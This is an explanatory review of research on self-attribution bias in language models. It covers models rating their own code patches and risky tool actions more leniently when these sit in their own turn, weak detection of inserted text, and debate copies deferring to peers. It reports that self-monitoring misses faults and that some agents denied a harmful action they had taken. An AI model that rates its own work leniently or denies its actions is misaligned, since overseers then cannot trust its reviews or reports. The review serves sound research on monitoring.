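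The model did back failing divisions in other versions of the task. When two copies decided together as equals, they backed the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another version, the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years and whose reputation and stock options depended on it. The model gave that division 68.95% of the money on average. It hadn't made any earlier choice, so the commitment came entirely from the description in the prompt.

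## Does the model have to have written the text itself?

The findings of two studies of leniency seem to conflict on whether real authorship matters. Tsui found a large blind spot for errors that the tested models hadn't written, so an error's position was enough to produce it. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate a text in their own turn most leniently when they generated it themselves. The leniency was often weak or absent when another model had written the text.

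### One patch rated in three places

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one of their main tests, a model reads a report of a fault in a real program, along with the relevant files, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). It then rates, on a ten-point scale, how likely the patch is to be correct. The researchers took the faults from SWE-bench, a standard collection, and chose ones that a weaker model had failed to fix. They ran each program's own tests to check whether the patch worked.

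The model rates a patch in one of three formats. In the same-turn format, it writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline format, a user's message in a new conversation presents the patch as a proposal with no named author.

The researchers measure how well the ratings separate working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches scored 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. So GPT-5 rated a failing patch above a working one in about 1 in 100 pairs in a new conversation, and in about 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the reply that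 contained it.

The score fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated nine out of ten has little room to rise. Either way, someone who uses the ratings to choose patches will accept more bad ones.

The baseline score also shows that GPT-5 knew enough to recognise its own failing patches, but it used less of that knowledge when the patch was in its own turn. Tsui's test of small models on their own real mistakes found much less unused knowledge. The two results are compatible, because GPT-5 is a far stronger model and only had to judge the patch, whereas Tsui's models had to produce the right answer. Still, 0.99 is very high for a rater that only reads the code, and it may not hold for other sets of faults.

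Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of risk. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it was in their own turn. They also tested models that use software tools, for example to read and send email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the same action was in its own turn. Large shifts in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

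In some computer-use trials, the model denied having taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. The researchers left these trials out of the comparison, so the reported shifts cover only cases where the model went along with the idea that the action was its own.

### Changing the author

Claude Sonnet 4 also rated GPT-5's patches, and its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patches were in Claude's own turn. A developer who tested a monitor only on another model's work could therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 but get about 0.9 when the monitor checked its own work. However, this comparison changes the rater and keeps the code the same, so by itself it might only show that Claude Sonnet 4 is less sensitive to the format than GPT-5.

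Khullar and colleagues had each model rate patches by every model in the group, with the patches shown both in the baseline format and in the rater's own turn. The average difference between the two ratings was largest when a model rated its own patches. The same pattern held for ratings of code correctness, security risk, and the harmfulness of short stories about moral dilemmas from Reddit.

The grid rules out the explanation that the baseline request just makes raters harsher, because that would lower the ratings of everyone's patches. It also removes much of the effect of shared ignorance, because a model that can't detect a fault in its own patch will miss it in both formats, so the fault doesn't affect the difference between them.

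Uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation. A model may be less sure about its own mistakes than about another model's, because it made them by following reasoning that looked right to it. If format affects ratings most when the rater is unsure, it would change the ratings of the rater's own work most, even if the rater never recognised that work. Sorting the patches by how certain the rater was in the baseline format would test this.

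In an appendix, the researchers write that they told the rater when a different model had produced the text. If they did so throughout the grid, the stated author changed along with the real one. The stated author probably can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the researchers found in a separate test that stating the author had little effect.

The bias sometimes appeared even when the model had not written the text. One set of 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, contained no actions by the models being tested. The models still often rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own turn.

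Essays gave the opposite result for most models. Khullar and colleagues had models rate how harmful a prewritten essay was in each of the two positions. Seven of the ten models gave harsher ratings on average when the essay was in their own turn. Gemma 3 27B had the largest shift toward harshness, at 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.74. The paper's main text says lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones in this test, which doesn't fit these averages well. Either way, position alone doesn't produce a consistent bias in ratings.

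A multiple-choice test comes closer to the research on commitment. Models rated every option, chose one, and then rated them all again. They raised their ratings of the option they had chosen. To check whether highlighting alone would raise an option's rating, the researchers compared the chosen option with others that they had highlighted themselves. The test included 1,000 questions with no answer, so that knowledge of the subject couldn't help.

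### Telling a model who wrote the text

If models were lenient because they believed they had written a text, telling them "you wrote this" should make them lenient. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in a user's message and varied only the stated author. They asked the model to rate its own action, named another model as the author, or gave no author. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by at most half a point on the ten-point scale. The same models gave much lower risk ratings when a patch they had written was in their own turn.

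Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a more consistent effect of labels. They used only prewritten text so that no model could recognise its own writing style. Ten models each chose 20 items from the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as a character or an event, and repeated this 30 times. The models then judged the selections on four seven-point scales, including originality and coherence.

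Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They then paired each judge's own selections with another model's selections that the judge had scored almost equally, and added labels. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9, and those labelled as another language model's averaged 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. The real source made almost no difference: under the "own" label, the averages for the two sources were 4.92 and 4.91.

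The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The gap Chae and colleagues found is about 7% of their scale's range, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of stated authorship weak because they compare it with the much larger combined effect of position and real authorship. Labels may also matter more for story ingredients than for code, since no test can settle whether a set of ingredients is good.

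In the latitude experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, however, the bias disappeared when the model was told that another model had given the visible answer. A label may therefore remove leniency more easily than it creates it, though nobody has compared the two effects on the same task.

Experiments that label text with a particular model's name don't isolate how a model treats its own work. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's texts under true and false names. Claude's text scored 60% when labeled as Claude's and 18.48% when labeled as Gemini's. The Gemini label lowered scores generally, which suggests that the judges were responding to the brand's reputation. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by naming no model.

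### How a model could recognise its own text

A chat model has only the text itself as evidence of who wrote it, so authorship as such can't affect a rating. The rating can be affected by how closely the text matches what the model would have written in that context, and text that the model really wrote will usually match best. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, the match wasn't exact because the software had removed the hidden reasoning that some models wrote before their patches, but they still found the bias.

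Models are poor at recognising their own text outside the conversation in which they wrote it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written various passages. With ten possible authors, a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, and most models did worse. When they had to pick the author from the ten, they did little better than chance.

The models' next-token predictions contain more information about authorship than these answers do. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a chat model's extra confidence after its own text is greatest when that text is in the assistant's turn.

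They followed this effect through training in one model family, OLMo-3. The base model showed no difference in confidence between its own text and other models' text. After training on example dialogues, the model was more confident on its own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers then extended the effect to text in a user's message and text with no chat format.

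This could partly explain self-attribution bias, because the extra confidence and the generous ratings are both strongest when a model's own text is in its own turn. But Asvin G. and Lindsey measured next-token predictions, not ratings, so the connection is a guess. A study could test it by checking whether the patches most predictable to a model are also the ones whose ratings rise most in its own turn.

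Models can also compare a text with what they were about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested this on Claude models. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. They then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually replied that it was an accident.

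Next they recorded the pattern of internal activity that appears when the model is about to talk about bread, and added that pattern to the model's activity while it read the sentence. The model then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. In the bread example, the reason was so odd that the model took it back.

The researchers repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, nor did planting the right word only after the forced answer, while they were asking about it. So the model seems to use what it had prepared to say beforehand to decide whether it meant to say a word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in other Claude models.

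Asvin G. and Lindsey later found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, and started its answer with "Haggis is". When told to report any inserted opening, the model usually did. It stopped reporting the insertion when they replaced its stored activity for the question with activity from a question about haggis, even if they made the change after it had finished its answer.

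The timing suggests that the model makes this comparison only when it has to report on its text. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that the comparison doesn't depend on the internal signals of surprise and uncertainty they had studied. A model could therefore write less confidently after inserted text without reporting the insertion, or report it without writing less confidently.

### How often models notice inserted text

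Wang and colleagues tested whether newer models detect text they didn't write, using harmless questions such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. After inserting text that argued for the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier message, they measured whether the model identified the text as inserted when asked and whether it returned to its usual preference.

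Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With more explanation of what to look for and room to reason, it identified up to 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Across the eight models, how often a model identified insertions was almost unrelated to how often it returned to its usual preference. In 28% of cases where the insertion was in an earlier message, Opus returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as inserted. When the insertion was at the start of its answer, Opus identified the text but still followed it in 28% of cases.

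Whether a model identifies inserted reasoning and whether it follows that reasoning seem to depend on different features of the text. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to identify it but hardly changed how often they followed it. That depended most on whether the reasoning argued against the model's usual preference. A model may therefore reject an inserted statement because the statement conflicts with its usual preference, without judging who wrote it.

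The models also relied on cues that have little to do with authorship. When Wang and colleagues showed them records of agents repairing code, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record as their own if the repair had succeeded. If leniency depended on claiming the work, models that claim successes more readily should be least lenient towards their failures. But Khullar and colleagues found that ratings were most generous for failing patches. Although the two studies used different models and tasks, together they suggest that a model can be lenient towards a text without first deciding that it wrote it.

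Models rarely remark unprompted that an earlier assistant message has been replaced. Wang and colleagues replaced assistant messages in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced message, and they seldom did.

### Continuing a text and judging it

The findings of Tsui and of Khullar and colleagues don't strictly contradict each other. Tsui never compared inserted errors with a model's real errors in the model's own turn, so that study can't show whether real authorship would make the blind spot larger. Khullar and colleagues never asked a model to continue from a faulty text. The models' tasks also differed between the two studies, which may explain why authorship matters in one and apparently not in the other. This is an inference, because neither study tested both tasks.

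Tsui's models can end their turn after the error because nobody asks them about it. Their training dialogues make ending the turn likely after a finished answer, whoever wrote it. A model might be able to detect that it didn't write "The answer is 3", but the results on detection suggest that it seldom checks unless asked.

In the previous-turn format, the patch is complete and the user asks for a verdict on it. The model can't end its turn without answering, so its tendency to stop has no effect. The remaining bias seems to depend on how well the patch matches the model's own expectations, which would fit the double-counting account of commitment. If a patch looks like what the model would have written, the model may treat this as a second piece of evidence that the patch is right, although both pieces come from the same source. GPT-5's ratings were least accurate in the same-turn format,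 which combines the two situations because the model rates the patch in the same turn that contains it.

Chen and colleagues asked for an audit in a new turn and still found large differences between message roles with inserted claims, which this explanation doesn't predict. Position can therefore still matter after the turn has ended, even when the model didn't write the error. Their strict scoring may account for part of the difference, because a rating can fall without the model naming a specific fault. They also inserted each claim into a solution the model had written, so most of the surrounding text was the model's own.

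The errors also differ in how easy they are to spot. Few models would call 1 + 1 = 3 correct if asked, wherever the sum appeared, and in the control by Kumaran and colleagues, a model usually abandoned an obviously wrong answer inserted as its own. A patch can look right and still fail its tests, which leaves a model more room to rate it generously. Authorship might therefore matter more in the patch study because the faults are harder to see, not because the model was judging text instead of continuing it.

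An experiment could separate these possibilities by using failing patches from the tested model and another model, matched for how easily the tested model spots the fault in a new conversation. All the patches would appear in the tested model's own turn. The model would continue working from the patch in half of the trials and rate the patch in the other half. If the difference in task explains the two findings, which model wrote the patch should affect the ratings much more than the continuations. If the difficulty of spotting the errors explains them, it should affect both about equally.

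## Do reasoning models and larger models still do this?

Reasoning models recover from planted errors in their own turn far more often than ordinary models. There is much less evidence that they rate their finished work more strictly. Making a model larger has no consistent effect on how leniently it rates its own work.

### Recovering from a planted error

When Tsui planted errors in the turns of reasoning models, the blind spot was small, and some models did slightly better on internal errors than on external ones. The table shows the share of internal errors from which each of six ordinary models and their reasoning versions recovered, averaged over the three question sets. For Qwen3, the two versions are the same model with reasoning switched off or on.

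| Ordinary model | Internal error | Internal error followed by "Wait" | Reasoning version, internal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's recovery rate from 4.5% to 89.4%, so the model already had the necessary knowledge. Adding "Wait" brought most of the ordinary models close to their reasoning versions and put two slightly ahead. Tsui concludes that reasoning models owe part of their advantage to practice in writing corrections rather than to greater ability. On school maths problems, QwQ-32B began with "Wait" unprompted after 72.5% of the errors and Phi-4-reasoning-plus after 67.7%.

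Training on long reasoning didn't remove the blind spot in every case. Tsui also tested two Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on 600,000 pieces of written reasoning. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters, recovered from 91.6% of the internal errors in school maths and 88.9% of the external ones, but it kept a blind spot of 23.3% on puzzles about working out an order from clues. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, recovered from about 49% of each kind of error in harder maths. On the trivial questions, it recovered from 90.6% of the external errors but only 46.2% of the internal ones, though it may still have ended its turn early after a one-line answer.

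Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage under their stricter scoring, which counts only explicit rejections. When the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning and the user asked for an audit, gpt-oss-20B named it in 76.7% of the maths tasks. DeepSeek-R1 named it every time, whichever message role the claim appeared under. But each role had only 10 to 13 trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

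Even with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-30B did less well, naming the false claim in 53.3% of the tasks, the same rate as Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the claim in system memory raised the rate to 83.3%, but repeating it in a user message or tool result made almost no difference. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 82.4% without any relabelling, on about 17 tasks. Reasoning training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score.

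Reasoning models can still pass over an error when nobody asks them to check. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks in which the model did not explicitly correct the false claim at first, and found 30 each for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B. They don't report how many tasks they tried, and some continuations may have corrected the error without saying so.

### Rating finished work

Khullar and colleagues tested whether more reasoning makes a model rate its own work less generously. They varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning before it rated the harmfulness of code. Larger budgets didn't consistently reduce self-attribution bias. This test covered only one model and one kind of rating, but GPT-5, also a reasoning model, was among the models that rated their own patches less accurately when the patches were in their own turns.

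The bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of new text makes the conversation less like the one in which the model wrote the code. If so, the extra reasoning would help by diluting the original context, not because the model thinks harder about the code.

These results don't conflict with Tsui's, because correcting an error while working and judging a text afterwards may require different abilities. A model can pass Tsui's test by solving the problem again, without deciding that the earlier text was wrong.

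Solving the problem again is also a better check on some tasks than on others. If a model recalculates a sum and gets a different number, at least one of them is wrong. But two different patches may both work, so to judge its first patch, the model has to find a fault in it or run the program's tests. If the model wrote a bad patch because it misunderstood the program, further reasoning may start from the same misunderstanding.

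Training may widen the difference. Developers commonly train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages a model to recheck doubtful steps when doing so leads to one. That reward doesn't directly teach the model to rate its finished work accurately. Nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical models with and without a reward for accurate ratings of their own work.

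*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that even older models without long reasoning detected and corrected their own errors at very different rates. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong maths solutions as wrong, but corrected 43 when asked to verify them. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 45. There was no matching test on correct solutions, so GPT-3.5 may have called most solutions wrong whether or not they were. The wording also differed, as the detection request asked about "this solution" and the correction request about "your previous solution". Still, Claude 3 Haiku's results show that a model can replace a wrong answer that it would have approved if asked for a verdict.

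### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes in long tasks

An agent that works for hundreds of steps accumulates its own errors in its input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured how such errors affect later steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn.

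Suppose a model has the same chance p of getting each step right. Its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is then p^t, and this falls to one half after

t = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

steps. A model that is right 99% of the time should therefore last about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B fell below one half within 15, because its accuracy declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if it started from a wrong total. The decline therefore wasn't just old mistakes carried forward.

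As a conversation grows, the input gets longer and contains more of the model's mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect. Accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

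Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to work step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking them to verify their answers removed only part of it.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards success may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Or the model may treat each turn as new, because the software deletes its reasoning from previous turns. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns from the input also helped ordinary models. The reasoning models may therefore have ignored the wrong answers without noticing that they were wrong. Ignoring earlier output would be less useful to a coding agent, which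 has to build on the files it has already written.

The wrong answers were always in the model's own turns, so the experiment doesn't measure leniency. The model may imitate a long run of wrong totals as it would a set of examples, and Sinha and colleagues note this similarity. Wrong totals from someone else might have the same effect.

### Larger models and runs of false claims

Larger models don't reliably have smaller blind spots. On Tsui's school maths set, the blind spot was smaller for Llama-3.3-70B (68.9%) than for Llama-3.1-8B (97.1%). On a harder maths set, however, it was almost the same for Qwen2.5-7B (75.5%) and Qwen2.5-72B (74.8%), according to Tsui's accuracy figures. On that same set, with reasoning switched off, it was larger for Qwen3-32B (89.0%) than for Qwen3-14B (64.0%).

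Chakrabarti's July 2026 finding that false claims snowball faster in larger models comes from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which wrote long factual answers on 401 topics. Claude then split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for evidence to support each one. Chakrabarti compared how often an unsupported claim (U) follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one (S):

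relative risk = P(next claim is U | this claim is U) ÷ P(next claim is U | this claim is S)

A relative risk of 1 means that a claim is no more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. Across all answers, the relative risk rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. But a model that knows nothing about a topic will produce one unsupported claim after another even if none influences the next. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the calculation using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, where the model evidently knew something about the topic. The next table shows the results, along with the difference between the two rates.

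| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

The relative risk rises with every increase in size, but the difference between the rates hardly changes after the second model. Most of the later rise in relative risk occurs because larger models make fewer unsupported claims after a supported one, which lowers the ratio's denominator. The smallest model made an unsupported claim after 74% of supported ones, so its relative risk couldn't have exceeded 1.35 even if every unsupported claim had been followed by another.

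Larger models were also less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another (50% for the largest, 80% for the smallest). So "faster" here means faster relative to the model's own usual error rate. An answer from the 8-billion-parameter model will contain fewer false claims, but relative to that model's usual error rate, they are more likely to come in runs.

The same caution applies to Chakrabarti's measurements of how accuracy declines within an answer. The estimated share of unsupported claims rose by 13.9% from start to end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and by 152.8% for a model with 32 billion parameters. These increases are relative to each model's starting share, which was 63.0% for the smallest model and 11.1% for the larger one. By the end, the shares would have reached about 72% and 28%, so the larger model was far more accurate throughout.

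Restricting the sample to mixed answers only partly controls for difficulty. An answer about a politician may move from a well-known career to an obscure childhood, and several claims about the childhood may be false because the model learned little about it. These errors would cluster even if the first had no influence on the second. Chakrabarti also didn't ask the models about their false claims separately, so the study doesn't show that the models could recognise these claims as false. Zhang and colleagues tried to show that in their work on snowballing.

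An intervention by Chakrabarti provides more direct evidence that what happens after the first false claim matters. While one model generated an answer, a larger model calculated its own probabilities for each next token. Where the two models' probabilities differed greatly, the software reduced how much the difference varied across the possible tokens but kept the average difference the same. With the best settings, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% in six models. But Chakrabarti tested this only in answers that already contained a false claim. The same adjustment might also prevent false claims in answers that have none yet, so the result doesn't isolate the influence of the first false claim.

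All the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the trend may not hold for reasoning models. The study also had no condition in which the false claim came from someone else, so it can't show whether models are more lenient toward their own errors.

### Harder errors in stronger models

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that the strongest of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, which the paper calls the "accuracy–correction paradox". DeepSeek-Chat solved 94.0% of 500 school maths problems but corrected only 16.7% of its wrong answers when asked to verify them. GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and corrected 29.1%.

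The proposed explanation, that the stronger model's errors are "deeper", is based on the kinds of error each model made. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic, which rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal. However, each model classified its own errors, so these proportions are uncertain.

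The evidence for the paradox is limited. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. It also left only 25 errors uncorrected, compared with 123 for GPT-3.5. A low correction rate here isn't evidence that models are lenient toward their own work, because they never saw the same solutions presented as someone else's.

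Still, a small blind spot in Tsui's test is limited evidence about deeper errors. A reasoning model checks its work before it answers, so the mistakes left in its finished answers are the ones its checks missed. The planted errors in the test are mostly easier to recognise, so a model could catch almost all of them and still overlook most of its own remaining mistakes.

The evidence on leniency in reasoning models also comes from an earlier generation. Tsui, Chen et al., and Khullar et al. all compared text in the model's own turn with the same text elsewhere. The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

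*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models review their own decisions, but not whether they would treat someone else's decision differently. Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, chose among four designs for software that serves language models. The models relied on a simulator with a deliberate flaw that made it recommend the wrong design in half of the 58 problems. The researchers then asked each model to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered, without giving it new evidence.

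The review helped the strongest models return to correct recommendations that they had wrongly abandoned, but it introduced new errors in several other models. It often changed how readily a model accepted the simulator's advice more than it improved the model's ability to tell good advice from bad. A model that identified the flaw could still choose wrongly, because it also had to work out whether the flaw affected the current problem.

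## Is text from another copy of the model treated as leniently?

Developers now run copies of one model as a team, with each copy reading and building on the others' output. They also use copies as checkers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on tests of that model, says the company often has Claude models review transcripts, including those of the model under test. If a copy is as lenient towards another copy's text as towards its own, such a review will miss errors it could have caught, and one copy's mistake can spread through a team.

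Suppose one copy writes a faulty patch, and a program passes the whole transcript to a second copy without comment, leaving the first copy's messages in the assistant's turns. The second copy receives exactly the input that the first would have received if it had continued, so the two will respond alike, apart from chance in how the software picks tokens. Even without an experiment, we can therefore expect the generous ratings that Khullar and colleagues found for patches in a model's own earlier turns to apply in full in this case.

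The answer is less clear when the second copy's input differs. Text by another copy (peer text) may arrive in a user's message or as a tool result. The program may also leave it in the assistant's turns but label it as someone else's.

### Predictions from the four explanations

The predictions in this table follow from the cause given in each of the four explanations of leniency, but the researchers who proposed those explanations didn't make the predictions themselves.

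| Explanation | Peer text in a user or tool message | Peer text in the reader's own assistant turns |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the text so far | Little leniency if models keep only one speaker's words consistent, some if they keep all text consistent | Leniency |
| Training without self-correction | Little leniency, because training dialogues include replies that correct other people | Leniency, even if a label names another author |
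| Message role | No more leniency than for anyone else's text | Leniency, even if a label names another author |
| Commitment to a choice | None, because the reader hasn't made the choice | Leniency, unless a label names another author |

The explanations predict mostly the same results for text in user and tool messages, so testing there does little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ for text in the assistant's turns that is labeled as another author's. The label should have a large effect if the cause is commitment, but little effect if the cause is the message role or a gap in training, because the chat template still marks the text as the assistant's.

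A model doesn't seem to overlook many faults in another copy's text just because the text resembles what it would have written, at least in the case of patches written by GPT-5. Resemblance could cause leniency in any message role, since a copy's text is as predictable to the model as its own. But when GPT-5's patches appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, GPT-5 distinguished the working ones from the failing ones almost perfectly. A second copy reading the patches would have received the same input.

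### Disagreements between copies

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied multi-agent debate, a method in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. At the end, the program takes the majority answer. In the main tests, five copies of one model had the same instructions, and each read the answer of one other copy, its peer. Choi and colleagues looked at cases in which an agent and its peer had given different answers, and measured two rates:

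- conformity, the share of these cases in which the agent moved to its peer's answer
- obstinacy, the share in which the agent kept its own answer

The conformity and obstinacy rates needn't add up to 1, because an agent can also switch to a third answer. Conformity minus obstinacy is positive if the agent switches to its peer's answer more often than it keeps its own.

A positive gap isn't necessarily a bias, since the agent may have found its peer's answer more plausible. Choi and colleagues therefore describe each agent by how much belief it has in every possible answer and how much extra weight, w, it gives an answer because of who gave it:

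conformity = (belief in the peer's answer + w_peer) ÷ total

obstinacy = (belief in its own answer + w_self) ÷ total

The total is the agent's belief in all the answers plus the two weights. Subtracting one rate from the other gives:

gap = [(belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own) + (w_peer − w_self)] ÷ total

The difference in belief comes from the answers themselves, and the difference in weight comes from the labels that say whose they are.

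Suppose an agent has a belief of 3 in its own answer, 2 in its peer's and 1 in all the others combined. It then adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 3 to its peer's, which brings the total to 10. Conformity is (2 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.5 and obstinacy is (3 + 1) ÷ 10 = 0.4, so the agent switches to its peer's answer more often than it keeps its own, although it believed its own more. If the prompt hides who gave which answer, the agent can't weight the two differently. With a weight of 2 for each, conformity is 0.4 and obstinacy is 0.5. Conformity minus obstinacy is therefore 0.1 with the labels and −0.1 without them, and the difference of 0.2 is the effect of the labels.

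Choi and colleagues estimated this effect by running debates with and without the labels and subtracting one gap from the other. Since the agents are copies, an agent should on average find its own answer and its peer's equally plausible, so the gap without labels should be close to zero.

The labels made agents more likely to side with their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. The table shows the gaps for two of the sets, school maths and the professional medicine questions from MMLU (a large collection of exam questions).

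| Model | Medicine, labels shown | Medicine, labels hidden | School maths, labels shown | School maths, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.302 | −0.157 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.124 | −0.096 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.036 | −0.054 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.190 | 0.111 |

Qwen-32B had the largest gap. On the medical questions, it switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without the labels, it switched in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. Both exceptions to the general pattern came from Mistral-7B, which was more likely to keep its own answers with the labels on these two question sets. The labels made GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, more likely to switch to its peers' answers on all four sets.

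Hiding the labels also changed two other things, which could account for part of the drop. The agent's own answer always came first and its peer's last when the labels were shown, but the order was random when they were hidden. A model that favours the last answer it reads would therefore seem to defer to its peer only in the labelled version. Both prompts also included the instruction to "consider these agents' opinions" and give an updated response, which referred only to the peer's answer in the labelled version but to both answers in the unlabelled one. This instruction might have moved the agent towards its peer's answer in the labelled version. Running the labelled debates with a random order and neutral instructions would show how much of the effect comes from the labels themselves.

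Whatever its cause, the pull towards peers made models more likely to give up right answers. When Choi and colleagues hid the labels from Qwen-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which it gave up a right answer for its peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which it replaced a wrong answer with its peer's right one fell by 14.9%. Yet accuracy after the debates hardly changed in the three models they compared. They argue that hiding labels shouldn't be expected to raise accuracy in general, because it gives the agents no new evidence about the question.

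The effect of the labels grew in a second round of debate, when agents read answers that the first round had already influenced. Giving the agents different roles, such as doctor and programmer, reduced the effect from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B on the medical questions. For Qwen-7B, the effect was smaller with four disagreeing peers than with one, although according to the main text, identity bias can compound as the number of peers rises.

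### Deference and leniency

An agent that defers gives up its own answer because someone else disagrees, and it may do so without being lenient towards the other's text. Either deference or leniency can lead an agent to accept a peer's error. But the conformity rate measures only how often agents change their answers, so a high rate isn't evidence that they overlooked a fault.

One debate shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. A seven-month-old baby drinking cow's-milk formula has persistent diarrhoea after a gut infection. A Llama-8B agent correctly answered that the baby temporarily lacked lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer wrote that lactose intolerance was the most likely cause, which supports the same answer, but then chose fructose intolerance. The agent repeated its case for the lactase answer, mentioned its peer's view, and switched to fructose intolerance.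 When the labels were hidden, an agent given the same two opinions chose the right answer.

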